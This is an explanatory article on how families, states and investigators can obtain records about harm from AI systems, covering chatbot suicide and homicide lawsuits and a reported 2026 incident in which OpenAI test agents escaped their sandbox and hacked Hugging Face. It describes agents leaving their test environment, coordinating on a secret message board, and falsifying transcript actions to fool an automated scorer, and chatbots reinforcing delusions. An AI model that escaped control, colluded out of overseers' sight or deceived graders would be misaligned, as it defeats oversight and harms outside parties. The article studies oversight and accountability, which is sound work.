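Some users of a popular chatbot will also die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on them. If 100 million people use it and their suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, 10,000 of them will die by suicide in a year, and some of those people will have discussed suicide with the chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot raises the risk, researchers would have to compare similar people who used it differently and know what happened to them.

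OpenAI stresses that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts several years before he started using it. The family's own complaint quotes him saying he had felt this way since he was about 11. This is good evidence that his suicidal thoughts did not begin with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could still have made him more likely to act on them. Under California law, a jury would generally ask whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, so the family does not have to prove it was the only cause.

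The chats are also an incomplete record of his life. OpenAI quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The log proves that he wrote this, but only the people around him could confirm whether he reached out and how clearly he asked for help.

Some of OpenAI's defences don't depend on the cause of death. It argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks the claims, according to The Verge's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Applying it to a chatbot is awkward because ChatGPT generated the replies itself.

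### The chats Suzanne Adams's estate could not get

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Dataconomy (2025) reports that in one exchange about a printer that worried him, ChatGPT suggested that his mother either was knowingly protecting it or had been conditioned to keep it switched on.

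The estate was in a much weaker position than the Raines because Adams was not the user. It had the conversations Soelberg made public, which contain no discussion of killing Adams, according to Fortune (2025). The complaint says OpenAI refused to hand over the rest, citing a separate confidentiality agreement.

Soelberg chose which conversations to publish, and he may have preferred replies that agreed with him. The rest might include advice to see a doctor, which would help OpenAI, or further claims about his mother, which would help the estate. A confidentiality agreement is a reason to restrict who sees the chats, but it wouldn't normally stop a court from ordering their production.

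One judge has acted quickly on a similar request. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge told the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unlike Adams's estate, she could point to an immediate danger. A search found no ruling on the estate's access to Soelberg's chats.

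Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal lawsuit about three weeks after Adams's estate sued. His estate probably has a better claim to his account, since it represents the user. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the one in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reported.

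### What became public in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case went further than most before it ended. Her 14-year-old son, who lived in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. She sued Google, the service's developer Character Technologies, and that company's two founders.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed and let Garcia treat the app as a product. Futurism explained that technology companies generally prefer to call what they sell a service, because product liability law does not cover services. According to Tech Justice Law, a group whose lawyers represented Garcia, the judge also found that she had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave Character.AI significant help. The judge did not decide whether Google actually knew.

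The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, without a trial. By then the public could read the judge's ruling and the complaint, which included some of the boy's chats. A search found no internal company records made public through discovery. The case therefore helped later families argue that a chatbot is a product, but gave them little new evidence about how the company had tested its chatbot.

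### What OpenAI can demand from the family

Companies can also use discovery to request records from the families suing them. OpenAI asked the Raines for the names of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with eulogies, photographs and videos, according to a Financial Times report cited by Futurism. The request covered "all documents relating to memorial services or events in the honor of the decedent".

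*OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos*, a commentary in Above the Law, harshly criticized this request but acknowledged a legal rationale. The family alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from friends and relatives, so OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding people who knew him. It could find them by asking for a list of his friends, teachers and relatives. A video of a eulogy adds little, because people speak differently at a memorial than they would under oath about whether he seemed isolated.

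Requests for medical and school records are easier to justify, because OpenAI disputes the cause of death and relies on Adam's earlier history. A California judge can limit a request if its intrusiveness clearly outweighs its likely value. But the family may have to argue over each request, and that could deter other bereaved parents from suing.

### The cases in late 2026

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the Raine and Adams cases with other state lawsuits over ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases in total and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.

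Coordination lets the families share discovery instead of each asking OpenAI for the same test results. Their experts could also compare several long chat histories. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the five people named in the wrongful death claims were between 16 and 48. If ChatGPT's replies deteriorated in the same way for all of them, Adam's writing style would be a less likely explanation. The experts would still need chat histories from users who raised the same subject and came to no harm.

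In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Searches found no trial date and no ruling on access to OpenAI's internal safety records, so the claims about rushed testing remain allegations.

Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more cases in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same week, using much of the same wording. A state does not have to build its case around one death, so it may have more reason to ask for records about many users.

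How much the public will see is uncertain. The Raines want only a selected part of Adam's chats to stay sealed, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would follow the court's decision. OpenAI will probably hand over its internal records only under a protective order, and if it settles before trial, as Character Technologies did, they may never become public.

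## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents: which records outsiders could demand

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. About 700 agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

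Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations on his own devices. The 2026 break-in involved no user, and OpenAI held nearly all the records of what its agents had done.

### The records

The incident left several kinds of evidence:

- a transcript for each agent, showing its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works
- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent each other
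- the settings of the evaluation, such as the agents' instructions and the safeguards OpenAI had switched off
- staff communications about the test, including any warnings
- whatever OpenAI told regulators and other authorities
- Hugging Face's own security logs
- the models themselves

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

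The transcripts are not entirely reliable. Of the roughly 1,300 that the investigators reviewed, at least 96 contained actions falsified by the agent. The falsifications they found were small tests and seemed aimed at fooling the software that scored the agents, not people. But a litigant relying on a transcript would still need a separate record to check it against. Hugging Face's logs could be that record for the attack itself.

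### Access requests

Article 15 of the GDPR covers only personal data, so an access request can't be used to obtain records that concern no identifiable person. This excludes most of the transcripts, which consist of an agent's commands and its reasoning about the test. The names some agents gave themselves don't make these records personal data, because the GDPR applies only to data about people.

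A few records probably do concern people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that some of the incidents in the complaint involved personally identifiable information.

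Suppose an agent opened a patient's file, and her name and diagnosis are now in its transcript. She could ask OpenAI for a copy of her data and ask where it came from. She might also get the surrounding lines if she needed them to understand what had happened to her data. She would not get the rest of the transcript or an explanation of why the agent opened her file.

Even this request could fail, because OpenAI could argue that the GDPR did not cover an internal test by its American company, since the test was neither part of its European operations nor a service to people in the EU. The patient would also have to find out that an agent had opened her file. If the database were in the EU, the organization running it would have to tell her about a breach that put her at high risk, but it might not know whose agent was responsible.

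### Incident reports and public records

A freedom of information request would have to go to an authority that had received a report from OpenAI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law exempts those reports from the California Public Records Act, along with the summaries that large developers must send the office about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised, combined information.

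OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The closest match is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether falsifying a transcript to fool an automated scorer counts.

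New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no report about the July attack. It will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer security, and much of a report on a cyberattack would probably stay secret under those two exceptions alone.

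The EU AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models it considers a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. Someone could still request a report under Regulation 1049/2001, and the Commission would have to consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the developer's commercial interests, unless it refused on grounds of public security. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to file a report about its research model.

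Requests for investigators' files would probably fail too. The Public Records Act exempts records of the California Attorney General's investigations, and the federal FOIA does not cover material that the Federal Trade Commission obtains by compulsion. The federal exemption may soon matter. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites September reports that the Commission was likely to escalate its probe into OpenAI and other developers.

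Officials can choose to publish their side of an investigation. For example, a letter that a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI on 4 August is public. In it, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticises OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. But a letter like this mostly repeats what OpenAI had already disclosed.

### What California could obtain

California first served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). This is an order to give evidence to an investigator, and the state can issue one without filing a lawsuit. The state sued on 16 November. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesman said the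 company had engaged constructively with the state and had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Outsiders would need to see OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas to tell which account is right.

The complaint says that during the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The count is a poor guide to severity, because an agent's brief visit to a forbidden website could count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

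The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools for obtaining records, and its claims justify using them widely. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. To prove this, the state needs to know what the safeguards were, whether OpenAI followed its own policies and what staff knew before the attack. The software's behaviour is central to these claims, unlike the contract claims against UnitedHealth.

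The state therefore has good arguments for obtaining the full transcripts, monitoring alerts, test plans, staff messages and records of the other incidents. It can also require OpenAI to prepare a witness to testify for the company, under a California rule similar to federal Rule 30(b)(6). Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection may cover part of OpenAI's internal investigation.

California's rules also let a party test or sample electronic data. The state's experts could ask to run the research model under controlled conditions, for example to measure how often it breaks rules when its task is impossible. A judge might hesitate to allow this, since the model has already attacked another company and OpenAI says that even its researchers can no longer use it. An easier first step would be to order OpenAI to preserve the model.

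Much less of this would become public, since most discovery material never reaches the court file and OpenAI will almost certainly ask for a protective order. If the state uses a transcript at trial or to support a motion on the main issues, California's court rules allow the judge to seal it only for an overriding reason. Those rules don't cover records filed in discovery disputes, so the public could not see the evidence on whether OpenAI withheld anything if those records were sealed. OpenAI would also have a legitimate reason to redact working attack techniques or other people's passwords from transcripts.

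The case is too new to have produced evidence. Even if the state demanded documents at the first opportunity, OpenAI's answers would not be due until late December.

### How the facts emerged

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from companies and researchers who published voluntarily. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. OpenAI, which says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July. Later that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) noted. The main early source was therefore Hugging Face's own records, which would have existed even if OpenAI had said nothing.

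OpenAI disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it released a 37-page technical report, and METR published its 91-page investigation the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's, including unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. But the company was describing its own failures, and METR did not see the report in advance or check its claims.

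### What METR received

METR sent two of its staff, joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, started work at its offices that evening and spent six days there over three visits. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and by the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They also had the main archive of messages and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents that sent well over 95% of the messages on the main board.

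At first they thought a word in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions left out agents' misbehaviour during training in May, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

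OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

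Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter if METR did not depend on developers' invitations.

The volume of material was another problem. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would contain roughly two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. A state's experts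 would face the same volume of material, but could use another company's model if the protective order allowed it.

### The embedded assessments

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, Mills reports. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

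The terms are similar to those METR accepted in August. The main improvement is that evaluators can be in place before something goes wrong, when they may notice warning signs that nobody would think to ask about afterwards. But an incident outside an evaluator's agreed scope might still require a new agreement. OpenAI must have negotiated the arrangement before the lawsuit, so the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted it, although the company already knew that California was investigating.

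### Agreement or compulsion

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI while METR was still finishing its report. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, contained 16 demands and gave OpenAI until 14 September to meet them. It covered much that METR had agreed not to examine.

| Subject | What METR received by agreement | What Alabama demanded |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions during the attack | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message archive | All documents |
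| Similar incidents at other times | Outside the scope | All documents |
| Safety measures during the test | Outside the scope | A detailed description and all documents |
| How OpenAI discovered the attack | Outside the scope | All materials |
| Safety concerns raised by staff | Outside the scope | The names of those who raised them, and all documents |
| The research model | No ability to run it | All materials on a "pre-release AI model", apparently this one |
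| People involved in the test | Conversations with nine researchers | The names of everyone involved |

Alabama's list shows what a state can ask for, but OpenAI may have handed over far less. A company can object that such demands are too broad, and a court may take months to decide. METR published its findings four weeks after reaching its agreement, while the newspapers suing OpenAI waited about two years for their sample of conversations.

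Cooperation also made METR's work better as well as faster. Its investigators could ask the people who had assembled the data what it contained, and when they noticed that something was missing, they could get it within days. A lawyer drafting a subpoena has to describe the records in advance. A request limited to records mentioning Hugging Face would have missed many of the messages that explain why the agents attacked the company.

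A subpoena has the advantage of not requiring the company's consent. If OpenAI had turned METR away, METR could have done nothing, whereas a state can ask a court to enforce its subpoena. A state also doesn't need the company to invite it back, and it can pursue the questions most likely to embarrass the company, such as whether staff had warned that the test was unsafe.

Alabama also required an OpenAI representative to swear that the search was complete, that nobody had concealed or altered anything, and that the company had withheld only legally privileged documents. OpenAI had to list the withheld documents and explain how any others had been lost. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that this was untrue, but it had no comparable legal protection if the assurance was false. Sworn answers can also be misleading, as the newspapers allege OpenAI's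 were, but a judge can punish a party for misleading answers.

Neither approach has yet publicly established why training produced agents that behaved this way. METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

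A body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, could combine technical expertise with legal powers. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested giving investigators the kind of access the Board gets. If companies refuse, the commenter argued, legislators should consider making investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

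The Board can issue subpoenas, and it uses engineers to work out what went wrong. Federal law also bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded with investigators. A similar rule for AI incidents could make companies more candid, but a company whose systems an agent had damaged would still need discovery to prove its claim.
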